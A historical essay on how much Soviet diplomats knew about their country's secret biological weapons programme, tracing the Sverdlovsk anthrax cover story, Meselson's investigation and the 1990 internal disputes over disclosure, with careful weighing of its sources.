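Secrecy separated the people who developed the weapons from those who would have planned their use. Alibek had worked in the programme for about thirteen years before he met anyone from the General Staff unit responsible for loading the weapons onto bombers and missiles. He learned more from officers during a cigarette break than from a month of official memoranda. He says the meeting, in 1988, was about intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for such missiles, which casts doubt on this claim. The separation itself is more believable, and may help explain why the Soviet Union built so much capacity to produce weapons that it had few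 good ways to deliver.

Even senior Biopreparat officials found it hard to tell how much their colleagues knew. Alibek used to leave Kalinin's office believing that the director had access to secrets that he himself did not. He later decided that Kalinin encouraged this impression to strengthen his own authority.

The political leaders depended on the organisations they were supposed to supervise for their information. By one account, only four people knew everything about the programme in 1990. According to Zilinskas, military intelligence habitually gave the General Staff greatly exaggerated figures about American forces, which the General Staff used to get money from the Politburo. A politician who doubted a report of secret American biological weapons would have had no independent expert to consult.

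Such a report may have affected what the programme produced. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas argued in their history that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were making one. The book suggests that false stories from American intelligence may have contributed to this. Leitenberg later concluded that the American deception did not influence the decision to violate the convention. Both claims can be true, because bad intelligence could have enlarged one part of a programme that Moscow had already chosen to have.

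Boris Yeltsin, the future Russian president, was once in much the same position as the imaginary official at Omutninsk. He was the Communist Party leader of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak there killed at least dozens of people and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. In *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, a Statecraft interview, the American biologist Matthew Meselson, who investigated the outbreak, says Yeltsin wrote that he asked the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, for the cause and never heard back. The interviewer cites a newspaper report that the KGB told Yeltsin the truth in the early 1980s, so his ignorance may not have lasted long.

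Meselson believes the story about meat began at the military laboratory, because the general in charge had strong reason not to tell Moscow that his institute had killed Soviet citizens. This is an inference from the general's motives. If it is right, the leadership at first heard the same false explanation that the Soviet Union later gave the rest of the world.

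## What did Soviet diplomats know when they defended the treaty, 1972–1988?

In March 1980 a Soviet diplomat told the United States that contaminated meat had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk, and the Foreign Ministry kept to this explanation for years. The diplomat may have believed it. An official who doesn't know that his government is breaking a treaty can't press it to stop, so the idea that diplomats bring treaty norms into their own governments depends partly on what these diplomats knew.

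Some Soviet diplomats may have heard about the weapons programme from a colleague or superior. Others may have suspected it, had reasons to wonder but decided not to ask, or known nothing. These cases are hard to tell apart afterwards because the diplomats would all have delivered the same denial. The evidence is also thin, consisting mainly of a defector's memoir, remarks that officials made after the Soviet Union collapsed, an American scientist's recollections, and the wording of the denials.

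### The minister and his officials

Andrei Gromyko is the diplomat most likely to have known about the weapons programme. He had been foreign minister since 1957 and joined the Politburo in 1973, two years before the Soviet Union ratified the convention. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected to the United States in 1978, described Gromyko and the Defence Ministry's handling of the treaty in his memoir as a cynical deception. If that is right, Gromyko knew that the Soviet promise was false.

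Shevchenko worked closely with Gromyko and was well placed to hear such things. But he is a single witness, and he published his memoir in the West when many readers were ready to believe the worst of Moscow. He had also left Soviet service before the Sverdlovsk outbreak, so he could not report what Gromyko learned about it. And Gromyko could have known that the generals meant to keep their weapons without knowing what Biopreparat was or which institutes belonged to it.

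According to Yeltsin, two of Gromyko's Politburo colleagues, KGB head Andropov and defence minister Dmitri Ustinov, learned the cause of the outbreak. Yeltsin said in an interview that the KGB eventually admitted that military work was to blame, and that Andropov then telephoned Ustinov and ordered the production facilities scrapped. He didn't say whether anyone told Gromyko. The National Security Archive, an American research organisation, reproduces the interview in its history of the dispute.

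In *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), the British journalist Urban reports that the Biopreparat defector Pasechnik thought many high-ranking officials must have known what such a large and expensive organisation was for. Pasechnik was reasoning from its size, and he had no inside knowledge of the Foreign Ministry. His argument is stronger for the ministries that supplied the money, buildings and staff. The Foreign Ministry supplied none of these, so its officials had no budget or building plans that might have made them curious.

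Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, told Urban that he worked out its aims from top-secret documents but discovered only after his defection that an international treaty banned the work. A diplomat in Geneva knew the treaty almost by heart but might never have heard of Pasechnik's institute. To recognise the violation, a person needed to know both what the treaty banned and what the laboratories were doing, and the Soviet state gave few people both kinds of information.

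Viktor Israelyan is harder to classify, and putting him in any of the four groups would be a guess. Dodis' *Israelyan, Viktor Levonovitch*, an entry in a Swiss database of diplomatic documents, lists him as head of the Soviet delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating body in Geneva, in 1989. His job was to defend Soviet positions, but that doesn't show whether anyone had briefed him on the laboratories or whether he had suspicions.

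Grigory Berdennikov, who was Russia's deputy foreign minister by January 1993, told Urban that the programme had been "one of the best guarded secrets of the old Soviet Union". This implies that the diplomats had not known, but it is weak evidence. Russia had by then admitted the violation, and a diplomat had good reason to say that his ministry had been deceived too. Diplomats could also have suspected that the programme existed even if it was well guarded.

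Berdennikov admitted that his ministry still did not really know what was going on inside Biopreparat. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'," he said. "So what can we do?" The admission is easier to believe because it was embarrassing for a deputy minister to make. It also complicates the distinction between officials who asked and officials who didn't. The ministry did ask, but it could ask only the people with most to hide, and it could not check their answer.

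Leitenberg also interviewed former Foreign Ministry officials. In his 2014 testimony, he draws on those interviews only to discuss whether American deception had influenced the decision to break the treaty, and he does not say what the officials knew at the time.

### The outbreak and the American question

A Russian-language émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first reports of the Sverdlovsk outbreak in October 1979, six months after it happened. They described a major accident with germs and estimated that thousands had died. In early 1980 the same newspaper reported that an explosion at a secret military installation had released anthrax, and large British and West German papers took up the story.

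American intelligence had already heard rumours. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA reported an émigré's claim on 15 October 1979 that 40 to 60 people had died, but judged the evidence too weak to blame the deaths on an illegal weapons stockpile. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, the military site that housed the Sverdlovsk institute, and signs that Ustinov had visited the city. In a later memorandum, the CIA called the evidence of an accident with a weapons agent circumstantial but "compelling".

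If Ustinov did go to Sverdlovsk that spring, the Defence Ministry's leaders probably had a good idea of the cause almost a year before the Foreign Ministry had to explain it.

The United States raised the matter during the convention's first review conference, held in Geneva from 3 to 21 March 1980. On 17 March the American ambassador in Moscow met Georgy Korniyenko, the first deputy foreign minister, and the embassy delivered a démarche. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan less than three months earlier, and relations were already bad.

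Viktor Komplektov, head of the Foreign Ministry's USA Department, delivered the reply on 20 March, the day before the conference ended. He insisted on seeing an American diplomat before noon, read out a statement and handed over a copy. The embassy sent its own informal translation to Washington the same day. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* (1980) contains the full text.

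### "Instructed to state"

Komplektov began by saying that the ministry was "instructed to state" what followed, but didn't say who had instructed it. Diplomats of every country speak on instructions, so the phrase doesn't prove that he doubted the statement or wanted to distance himself from it. It does fit a system in which Central Committee staff wrote the diplomats' directives. Whoever approved the final text, the facts about Sverdlovsk had to come from the military, the KGB and the health authorities, who had been there.

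Komplektov said that "the Soviet side" strictly fulfilled all its obligations under the convention. Under Soviet law and practice, he said, "the appropriate State Institutes of the USSR" guaranteed that the country observed the treaty. The translator probably meant government institutions in general, not research institutes, and Komplektov did not name any.

Komplektov's statement could have reassured a foreign lawyer, because it echoed Article IV of the convention, which leaves each state to enforce the ban at home. But the bodies with authority over military laboratories, the Defence Ministry and the VPK, were running the programme. The American certificates of January 1976 had at least come from named departments, whereas nobody outside the Soviet government could tell from Komplektov's statement whom to hold responsible if the guarantee proved false.

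He cited the June 1975 declaration as support. He mentioned no later inspection, audit or inquiry, so his only evidence for Soviet compliance in 1980 was a false statement another Soviet representative had made five years earlier.

He was much more specific about the outbreak. He said that anthrax had broken out naturally among animals in the Sverdlovsk area in March and April 1979, and that people had caught the intestinal form of the disease by eating meat from cattle sold in breach of veterinary rules. He added that the press had printed warnings and that the authorities had imposed no quarantine. He did not say which doctors or officials had established this, or how many people had died. He also did not mention the military institute, whose presence in the city was the reason the Americans were asking.

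From this he concluded that the outbreak had nothing to do with the convention and that Washington had "absolutely no basis" for its question. Komplektov answered within three days but offered no documents, no meeting of experts and no visit, so he met the convention's duty to consult only in form. He accused the Americans of using an invented pretext to "cast a shadow" on the treaty during its review conference.

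Komplektov did not say in the statement that the Foreign Ministry had investigated the outbreak or had its own knowledge of the cause. A diplomat who knew the truth might have chosen this wording to protect himself if the story collapsed, but one who knew nothing would have had to use it because he had nothing else to go on. The statement is therefore good evidence that the ministry was passing on other people's assurances, but it reveals little about what Komplektov believed.

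Komplektov's parting comment is a little more revealing. As he walked the American to the door, he complained that everything the ambassador had told Korniyenko on 17 March had appeared in the press within 24 hours, and that this happened "every time". He said it confirmed the accusation at the end of his statement. He seems to have seen the question as a propaganda move, though he could have been acting. If so, he had a convenient reason not to ask his own side more. "Did not ask" is the most likely description of Komplektov, but it rests on a single remark recorded by an American diplomat.

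The American diplomat replied that the embassy could not accept the charge about motives. He said the United States had to raise the matter before the conference finished because evidence was accumulating. Four days later TASS, the Soviet news agency, published an article, "A Germ of Lying", which repeated the account of a natural outbreak and accused Washington of psychological warfare.

### Why a diplomat could believe it

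The Carter and Reagan administrations sent six or seven démarches about Sverdlovsk. The ministry answered as Komplektov had, complaining that the Americans were damaging the convention or détente. An official who read these exchanges closely would have noticed that his government kept refusing to let investigators into the city. Moscow had an ordinary explanation for this too, because Sverdlovsk was a restricted military area long closed to foreigners.

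The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, correctly concluded that Soviet work had gone "far beyond" what the treaties allowed, partly because the programme was too large for any reasonable protective purpose. But a Soviet diplomat would also have seen the Americans make serious mistakes. The Reagan administration combined its accusation about Sverdlovsk with a charge that Soviet allies were attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain". Investigators later found the yellow rain charge unsubstantiated. A diplomat who knew that one American accusation was weak could easily dismiss the others.

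Respected American scientists also doubted their government's account of Sverdlovsk. The CIA brought in Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to help examine the evidence. In the Statecraft interview he recalls why he thought the meat story plausible. According to textbooks, anthrax developed within five to seven days of exposure, but new cases had appeared in Sverdlovsk for about six weeks. A cloud of spores would have passed in hours, whereas people might go on eating bad meat from a refrigerator for weeks. American intelligence analysts noticed the same problem and explained it by supposing that an airborne release came first and contaminated meat afterwards.

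Meselson also learned of an American physicist who lived in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and drove his children to school every weekday. He heard about the epidemic only after he returned to the United States. An official in Moscow, much farther from the outbreak, could also have missed it.

At least one Soviet official acted as though he had nothing to fear from an inquiry. According to an American diplomatic report that Statecraft quotes, Valentin Falin, whom Statecraft identifies as a Soviet diplomat, suggested at a Pugwash meeting that the World Health Organization investigate the true cause of the outbreak. Pugwash is a series of conferences for scientists and public figures from both blocs. A Soviet general at the meeting did not object. The Americans suspected that Moscow would stage-manage any visit so that the investigators could reach no conclusion.

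They may have been right, but the trick would have been dangerous. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had treated the patients and done the autopsies, and an experienced foreign pathologist might have asked to see the tissue. Falin's suggestion makes more sense if he believed the official story, or at least did not know for certain that it was false. But the report is second-hand, and he may have been confident that somebody else would block the visit.

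Meselson's attempts to visit Sverdlovsk followed a similar course. He met Kiril Dumayev, who handled chemistry at the VPK, and asked to go. Dumayev replied, "Why not?" After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Dumayev wrote that the time was no longer suitable. When Meselson tried again through the Health Ministry, an official replied that he had gone to Sverdlovsk himself to save Meselson the trouble and had found nothing there.

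Eventually Sergei Kislyak, a Soviet diplomat who later became ambassador to the United States, telephoned Meselson to invite him to Moscow instead. There Meselson met several people involved in the affair, including Pyotr Burgasov, and a Soviet general told him that bad meat had caused the outbreak. Meselson published what they had said. Nothing in his account indicates what Kislyak, who arranged the conversation, knew about the outbreak.

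### The expert witness

Burgasov became the most important Soviet witness on Sverdlovsk. In 1986 he presented the meat explanation at the second review conference in Geneva. In April 1988 he and other Soviet specialists presented it again, with examples of autopsy data, at scientific meetings Meselson had arranged in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

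Burgasov appeared as a senior doctor from the health service, but he was also a general. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet leadership put a marshal in charge of defence against biological weapons after the Second World War, and Burgasov was one of his two deputies. The other was Smirnov, who later headed the 15th Directorate, so both men came from the same small circle of military doctors.

This made him very useful to the Foreign Ministry, whether or not its officials understood why. Diplomats couldn't discuss lung tissue or the infection of cattle with a Harvard biologist, so they needed an expert, and most Soviet anthrax experts worked in military biology or in institutes that reported to it. Komplektov had relied on unnamed state bodies in 1980. By 1986 his ministry had a general with medical evidence, but the information still came from people with an interest in the story. Outsiders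 found the new account more convincing than the earlier one, and Soviet diplomats probably did too.

### The missing coordinates

The 1986 conference also agreed on confidence-building measures under which each country was to declare where its high-containment laboratories were. The Soviet Union admitted that it had a military microbiology laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and presented all such work as defensive. The Foreign Ministry could not complete the declaration by repeating a denial, because it needed the laboratory's latitude and longitude.

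Meselson says that the Defence Ministry refused to supply the laboratory's coordinates. In Geneva, a Foreign Ministry official named Nikita Smidovich asked him to step outside, explained that he had to report the location but couldn't get it from the military, and asked whether Meselson could find it. Meselson found it for him. A senior CIA official had once given Meselson the site's exact position, in case his hosts in Sverdlovsk tried to show him the wrong building. If he gave Smidovich the same coordinates, the Soviet Foreign Ministry got the location of a Soviet laboratory from American intelligence.

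The story comes from a 94-year-old man recalling events more than thirty years earlier, and he gets other details wrong in the same interview, such as dating his first visits to Sverdlovsk to 1990 and 1991 instead of 1992 and 1993. But American documents support part of his story. The U.S. State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989) records that Washington asked Moscow for the location of the Sverdlovsk facility in July 1988. Moscow answered in August, then corrected the location in December. It is unclear what was wrong with the first answer or who supplied the correction. The Foreign Ministry had evidently passed on a mistaken location for a major military institute, and it corrected the mistake in winter, when there could have been snow in Geneva.

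Smidovich's responsibilities are also consistent with this account. According to minutes from the US National Academy of Sciences (1989), he joined American and Soviet scientists for lunch in Moscow that October, after a meeting on strengthening the convention. The Americans thought the Soviet side was preparing advice for its government before the next review conference.

Smidovich may already have had the coordinates and wanted to find out how much the Americans knew, but he had little to gain from confirming their interest in the site. The American government had been asking about it openly for eight years. He also took some risk by telling a foreigner that his own Defence Ministry was withholding information from him.

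Smidovich is therefore the best-documented case of a diplomat whom the military kept uninformed. He couldn't get a map reference from another ministry for a laboratory whose existence Moscow acknowledged, so its officers are unlikely to have told him what went on inside the laboratory. But he must have wondered what else they were withholding. He probably belonged to two of the groups at once, because nobody had told him the truth and he had good reason to suspect that something was wrong.

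Civilian scientists faced the same restrictions. The day after the Moscow meeting, the Americans visited the army's Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad. Their leader, Joshua Lederberg, had told his hosts that it was as important for Soviet scientists to see the institute as for his own team, but the only member of the Soviet delegation who went with them was a colonel. Dmitry Lvov, an eminent virologist in the delegation, had never been inside.

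### How Meselson's team found the cause

Evidence in Sverdlovsk eventually disproved the ministry's account. Meselson went there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. His team tried to find out how the victims had caught the disease and where they had been when they caught it.

Local pathologists had kept tissue from the autopsies. According to the National Security Archive, slides from the area between the lungs showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. That ruled out meat as the cause for these patients, but it couldn't show where the spores had come from.

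The team needed a map of where the victims had been during the day. A member of the Russian parliament had asked Yeltsin whether families of the dead were entitled to larger pensions, and had obtained a list of names and addresses from the KGB. Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist and Meselson's wife, went from house to house with a questionnaire. Only one household did not invite her in. The most important question was where each victim had worked, or whether they had stayed at home during the day.

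When the team plotted the answers, nearly all the victims fell within a narrow band that ran southeast from Compound 19, past a ceramics factory. Meselson recalls two exceptions, both truck drivers who might have crossed the band at work. Beyond the city, the same line led to villages where sheep and cattle had died, the furthest about 50 kilometres away. Meselson had noticed part of this pattern in 1980. A Soviet veterinary journal had named villages with sick animals, apparently to support the official story, and he found that four of them lay in a straight line. He thought at the time that a road might explain this.

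Meselson used weather records to date the release. Major airports reported the wind every three hours to the World Meteorological Organization in Geneva, and a graduate student there sent him the figures. They showed only one day when the wind blew along that line throughout. Hayadan, an Israeli popular-science website, gives the date of the release as 2 April 1979.

The team explained the long run of cases using studies from the 1950s, which indicated that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms. People exposed on a single day could therefore fall ill throughout April and into May, without a second wave of infection from meat. The findings also showed that people and animals had been exposed at almost the same time. This removed another argument for the Soviet version, which had relied on vets reporting dead animals before doctors reported dead patients.

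Meselson and his colleagues concluded in *Science* in November 1994 that spores from the military site had caused the outbreak, which killed at least 68 people by the National Security Archive's count. The tissue samples, victims' addresses and wind data together make a very strong case, because each came from a different source and the Soviet military had controlled none of the weather records.

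The team's estimate of the amount released was more controversial. Meselson put it between a few milligrams and a gram. American intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. The difference mattered legally because the convention permits protective research, which might lose a gram, while a loss of several pounds would point to production. The map could not settle this, and the case for production rests on later testimony about what the institute did. Zilinskas says the institute's main function was to mass-produce agents for weapons.

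In 1980, the Foreign Ministry could have admitted an accident without admitting a violation by attributing the release to vaccine work. Some American scientists proposed this explanation. But it would have led at once to requests to see the laboratory, whereas a story about a meat market gave foreigners no reason to visit a military site. General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official for biological defence at the Russian Defence Ministry, came close to the vaccine explanation in 1998. He told an interviewer that in 1979 the institute's laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax bacteria for testing vaccines, and that his computer analysis suggested sabotage by someone trying to discredit the institute.

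## What happened in 1990, when the Foreign Ministry proposed to say more?

When Burgasov told American scientists the story about bad meat in April 1988, the Politburo had been discussing how to get rid of the weapons that the story helped to hide for more than a year. Leitenberg traces this discussion in Politburo documents back to November 1986. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, where he works, link the discussion to negotiations for a treaty banning chemical weapons. Moscow expected that treaty to bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites, and inspectors looking for nerve gas might have come across biological weapons.

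The Politburo planned to destroy the stocks and the lines that filled munitions, and to keep the rest of the programme. This made sense for a government expecting visitors, because a laboratory that studies anthrax can pass for a vaccine laboratory, while a filled bomb has no protective use. According to the slides, the Politburo allowed 18 months for the work, until about May 1988, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, into 1990. Leitenberg thinks the destruction began only in late 1989. Advanced research and production continued throughout, and officials expected production to go on until mid-1991, even though they were supposed to be destroying the existing stocks.

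The prospect of inspection under a treaty about a different kind of weapon therefore affected the programme before any inspector arrived. As far as anyone can tell, the biological convention had prompted no such discussion in its first eleven years. But the available Central Committee documents begin only in 1986, so records of an earlier discussion may still be in closed files.

By negotiating the chemical treaty, Soviet diplomats had helped to create this pressure, most of them probably without knowing it. Eduard Shevardnadze, who succeeded Gromyko as foreign minister in 1985, may have known more because he was a full member of the Politburo. The main obstacle for his officials was that nobody had admitted the programme to them, so they could not press for its end. The Soviet Union's yearly declarations under the convention still described its work as purely defensive.

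The programme's managers had much better access to the leadership. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2011), a talk based on Hoffman's history of the end of the arms race, reproduces notes Katayev took on 27 July 1989, when Biopreparat's director, Yury Kalinin, appeared before a Politburo commission. According to the notes, Kalinin called biological weapons the poor man's atom bomb and put the cost at 2,000 dollars for conventional weapons, 800 for nuclear, 60 for chemical and 1 for biological, though the unit is unclear. He was still recommending the weapons to senior officials because they were cheap, nearly three years after the Politburo began planning to destroy the stocks.

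### The defector and the December note

Vladimir Pasechnik left for Britain three months later, in late October 1989 according to both Hoffman and Leitenberg. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes. Over several months he told British officials how large Biopreparat was and what it was trying to do, and Britain quietly shared his information with the United States.

Until then most foreign questions had been about one outbreak near one military site, in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet spokesmen had an explanation for it that respected American scientists accepted. But Pasechnik could describe a network of supposedly civilian institutes. By that winter a few British and American officials probably knew more about Biopreparat than almost anyone in the Soviet Foreign Ministry.

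They did not use the information at once. President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December, less than a month after the Berlin Wall fell, and neither man mentioned the subject. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk Hoffman gave in 2009, attributes their silence to more urgent political concerns, namely the future of Germany and Gorbachev's shrinking power at home.

Soviet officials understood what Pasechnik could reveal and began to prepare for questions. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) summarises, in order, the main documents from the Katayev papers that show what they did next. The earliest is a draft reference note on the causes of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, dated 19 December 1989, and its author mentions persistent questions from abroad and at home.

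Some of the foreign questions came from Washington. In August 1988 Moscow replied to one about the Sverdlovsk laboratory and asked in return for fuller information about every laboratory doing protective research under contract to the Pentagon. The State Department (1989) thought the reply gave it a useful basis for asking more about Sverdlovsk and about Soviet military biology in general.

According to the December note, senior officials had discussed how to respond and had decided to keep saying that the outbreak had natural causes. But the note's author also hints that the military compound might have been involved, so at least one person preparing the Soviet position doubted the official story when the leadership chose to continue with it.

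### Six days in January

On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution. The draft proposed telling Western governments that the accident at Sverdlovsk was under investigation. It also suggested exchanging some information with the United States about the accident and other biological weapons questions. Hoffman calls this a "very modest effort" at openness.

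Even so, the proposal would have changed the Soviet position. The ministry had claimed since March 1980 to know what caused the outbreak, and it could hardly announce an investigation without conceding that its explanation might be wrong. The proposal could have come in good faith from an official who didn't know the cause, or from one who did and saw it as a way to abandon the meat story gradually without confessing.

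The Foreign Ministry needed a Central Committee resolution to change what it told foreigners about Sverdlovsk, and to get one it had to show the text to the people most likely to object. Even if they had agreed, it would have depended on the Defence Ministry for the information it wanted to exchange. The Defence Ministry had earlier refused to give Smidovich the coordinates of its Sverdlovsk laboratory, so it was unlikely to share much.

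Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected on 10 January. He wrote that there had been no accident at the military compound. He also opposed any exchange with the Americans, because it would contradict all the Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons.

Yazov's two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the Soviet Union had never had the weapons, an honest exchange of information would have supported its statements. He may have meant only that agreeing to an exchange would look like an admission, which a minister with nothing to hide could also have worried about. But his own ministry held the stocks, so he more likely feared what an exchange would reveal.

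On either reading, he was using the Foreign Ministry's earlier denials as a reason for more denials. Soviet diplomats had been issuing them since June 1975, and each one made it more embarrassing to say anything else. An official who had delivered a false statement in good faith in 1980 now had to defend it or explain why he had been wrong for ten years.

The Foreign Ministry gave way the next day, 11 January. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, wrote that the passage was "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and it was removed from the resolution. By blaming the wording, he could withdraw the proposal without saying whether he still agreed with it, and Yazov did not have to win an argument about what had happened in Sverdlovsk.

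Two members of the Central Committee staff, one of them Katayev, still thought Karpov had gone too far. They commented that he should not have circulated the draft and that he had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. But the ministry had sent the draft to only 15 people, all inside the Soviet system. The staff members were treating a proposal to change policy as a breach of secrecy. By that standard, an official needed permission to discuss the subject with his own colleagues before he could argue for telling the Americans more.

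Their complaint also suggests that Karpov knew something worth disclosing. It doesn't show how much he knew, because in such a secretive system even implying that there was something to investigate might have counted as disclosure.

In January 1990, the Foreign Ministry mainly lacked the authority to say more. Whether it also lacked the will is harder to judge. Karpov gave up within a day, and Hoffman reports no attempt by Shevardnadze to take the dispute to Gorbachev. But Karpov was only a deputy minister, and the defence minister had objected in writing to him raising a subject he supposedly had no right to discuss. Defying that objection would have risked his career with little chance of success.

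Another proposal for openness eventually succeeded. In February 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested inviting American scientists and journalists to Sary Shagan, a secret test site, to disprove official American claims about Soviet laser weapons. According to the National Security Archive, Central Committee staff advised against the visit because the Americans would see how old the equipment was. The Central Committee rejected the idea within a week. Velikhov took a group of Americans there anyway in July 1989, and one of them, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, called what he saw "sort of a relic".

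Velikhov knew what his visitors would find, and it supported the Soviet case, even if it embarrassed the engineers, whereas an honest account of the biological programme would have proved the American case. His success is therefore weak evidence that Karpov could have won by being more persistent.

### The accusation and the letter

By Hoffman's account, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint démarche on 14 May 1990. The people they saw included Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy, who took detailed notes. They told him their governments had information that the Soviet Union was running a large, secret biological weapons programme.

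Other sources disagree about the date and the recipient. Leitenberg's testimony puts the démarche in mid-March but also counts the Western approaches to Soviet leaders from May onwards, so March is probably a slip. The University of Maryland slides give 15 May in one place and name Grigory Berdennikov as the recipient. Hoffman's date is the most reliable because it fits the documents Soviet officials produced in response. The ambassadors took their protest to several people, so Berdennikov may well have received it too. If he did, he had known about the accusation for more than two years when he told Urban in 1993 that the programme had been one of the best-guarded Soviet secrets.

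The two governments wanted to settle the matter privately, and they kept to this for a long time. In January 1993, the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the exchanges with Moscow had been confidential and that the government had no plans to publish them (Hansard, 1993). Their discretion spared Gorbachev a scandal when both wanted him to stay in power. It may also have weakened any Soviet diplomat who favoured more openness, because he couldn't tell his colleagues that the denials had already failed in public.

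The démarche gave the Foreign Ministry facts, although they came from foreign intelligence services. Regardless of what he had known before, Bessmertnykh now had a specific accusation from the American and British governments in his own notes. He could suspect them of exaggerating, but he could no longer say that he had not been told.

Gorbachev asked for an explanation from Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defence industries. Zaikov replied on 15 May with a letter to both Gorbachev and Shevardnadze. The slides quote him as saying that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had "12 recipes and means for using them". The convention had been in force since 1975, so Zaikov was admitting that the Soviet Union had broken it.

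The letter was also incomplete and partly false. According to the slides, it contained disinformation and a claim that the United States was doing the same thing. Hoffman calls it very selective and takes it as proof that Soviet officials lied to each other and to their own president as well as to the world. A reader with no other source would have learned that the country had a secret to protect, but not how large it was. The claim about the United States would also have given him an excuse for protecting it.

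Zaikov signed another paper that day, in which he, Shevardnadze, Yazov, the KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov and two others recommended directives for the coming talks with James Baker, the American secretary of state. The Politburo of the party's Central Committee approved them on 16 May (CC CPSU Politburo, 1990). The directives cover subjects such as how heavy a vehicle must be to count as a battle tank and how large an area mobile missile launchers may use.

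Biological weapons take up one short passage near the end. Shevardnadze was to praise the consultations begun with the Americans and say that Moscow hoped to remove existing concerns before the convention's review conference in September 1991. He was also to propose that delegations draft an agreement on openness that autumn. The passage includes no admission and no mention of the démarche the ambassadors had delivered the day before the six men signed.

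The Politburo told Shevardnadze what to say if the Americans raised some other subjects. For instance, it gave him a fallback position on heavy missiles and told him to follow earlier instructions on medium bombers. It gave him no approved answer to the charge that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. Officials had probably written the passage before the démarche arrived, but at least two of the men who signed the paper, Zaikov and Yazov, already knew why the Americans might ask.

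### The drive to Zagorsk and the official reply

On 17 May Shevardnadze took Baker to the monastery at Zagorsk, northeast of Moscow. One of the Defence Ministry's three biological institutes was in the same town. The two men travelled in Shevardnadze's limousine with only their interpreters. Baker brought up biological weapons and gave Shevardnadze a short paper on what the United States knew. He later recalled Shevardnadze saying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out".

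Two days earlier Zaikov had addressed a letter to Shevardnadze admitting that the Defence Ministry had such weapons in 1985. If Shevardnadze had read it, he already knew part of the answer. Hoffman points out that Shevardnadze spoke in the present tense, perhaps to avoid discussing the past. But he may also have believed that the work had since stopped, or he may not yet have studied the letter in a week full of talks about missiles and Germany. We can't tell which is true from Baker's memory of one sentence.

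According to the slides, the VPK and Biopreparat, the bodies under accusation, wrote the Soviet response to the démarche. Alibek and Handelman write that the VPK's latest five-year plan had set out nearly 300 projects for Biopreparat, so the officials who wrote the denial worked for the organisation that had ordered the research.

Alibek, then Biopreparat's first deputy director, took the text to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. In the version on the slides, Karpov said he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and added, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The slides also quote Alibek's memoir, where the phrase is "A lie from beginning to end."

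Alibek is the only witness to this conversation, and the two versions differ. He published his memoir nine years later, and other specialists dispute some of its more dramatic claims. He might have embellished Karpov's words to make a better story about a diplomat who saw through the lie.

The Katayev papers still make the story more believable. They show independently that four months earlier Karpov had been involved in a proposal for more openness and that Central Committee staff had accused him of disclosing information. Alibek's memoir appeared in 1999, before the Hoover Institution acquired the papers, so he could not have adjusted his account to match them, though he might have heard about the January dispute from colleagues at the time. The general sense of the remark is probably right, but the exact words are unreliable.

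If Karpov said something like this, by then he knew the most important fact, that the reply was false, even if he had no idea what particular institutes were doing. He could have refused to handle it, but others could have sent it without him. He had also learned in January what happened when he proposed a much smaller change.

### "We have no biological weapons"

Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in Paris in July. The two ministers were due to meet again on 1 August near Lake Baikal in Siberia, and this time Shevardnadze would need a proper answer. Officials met on 27 and 30 July to write it in the office of Zaikov, the Politburo member who supervised the weapons industries. Zaikov therefore oversaw the drafting of the foreign minister's statement on a treaty that the Foreign Ministry had negotiated.

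The draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the final talking points he used, *Biological weapons*, contain the same central denial. Shevardnadze was to say that no activity "at the present time" breached the convention, and to add, "We have no biological weapons."

Neither sentence deals with the past, so Shevardnadze could avoid repeating the claim that the country had never had the weapons. But both were false, because research and production were continuing and, according to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union still held stocks in 1990. The military was destroying those stocks between 1989 and 1991, which may have made the second sentence easier to say, since someone in Zaikov's office could argue that it would soon be true.

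In the earlier draft, Shevardnadze says only that the political leadership had looked into compliance and that the government was considering a new law. In the final text, he also says that the leadership had taken "special decisions" and had instructed the authorities to ensure rigorous compliance. The addition was probably meant to reassure Baker, but it could also have led him to ask why special decisions were needed if the Soviet Union had always complied.

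The proposed law would have made violating the convention a crime. Shevardnadze was to say that the American example seemed useful. Article IV of the convention had required a domestic ban since 1975, and Komplektov had told the Americans in 1980 that Soviet law already guaranteed compliance. Yet in 1990 Shevardnadze was telling them that the government was still considering criminal penalties.

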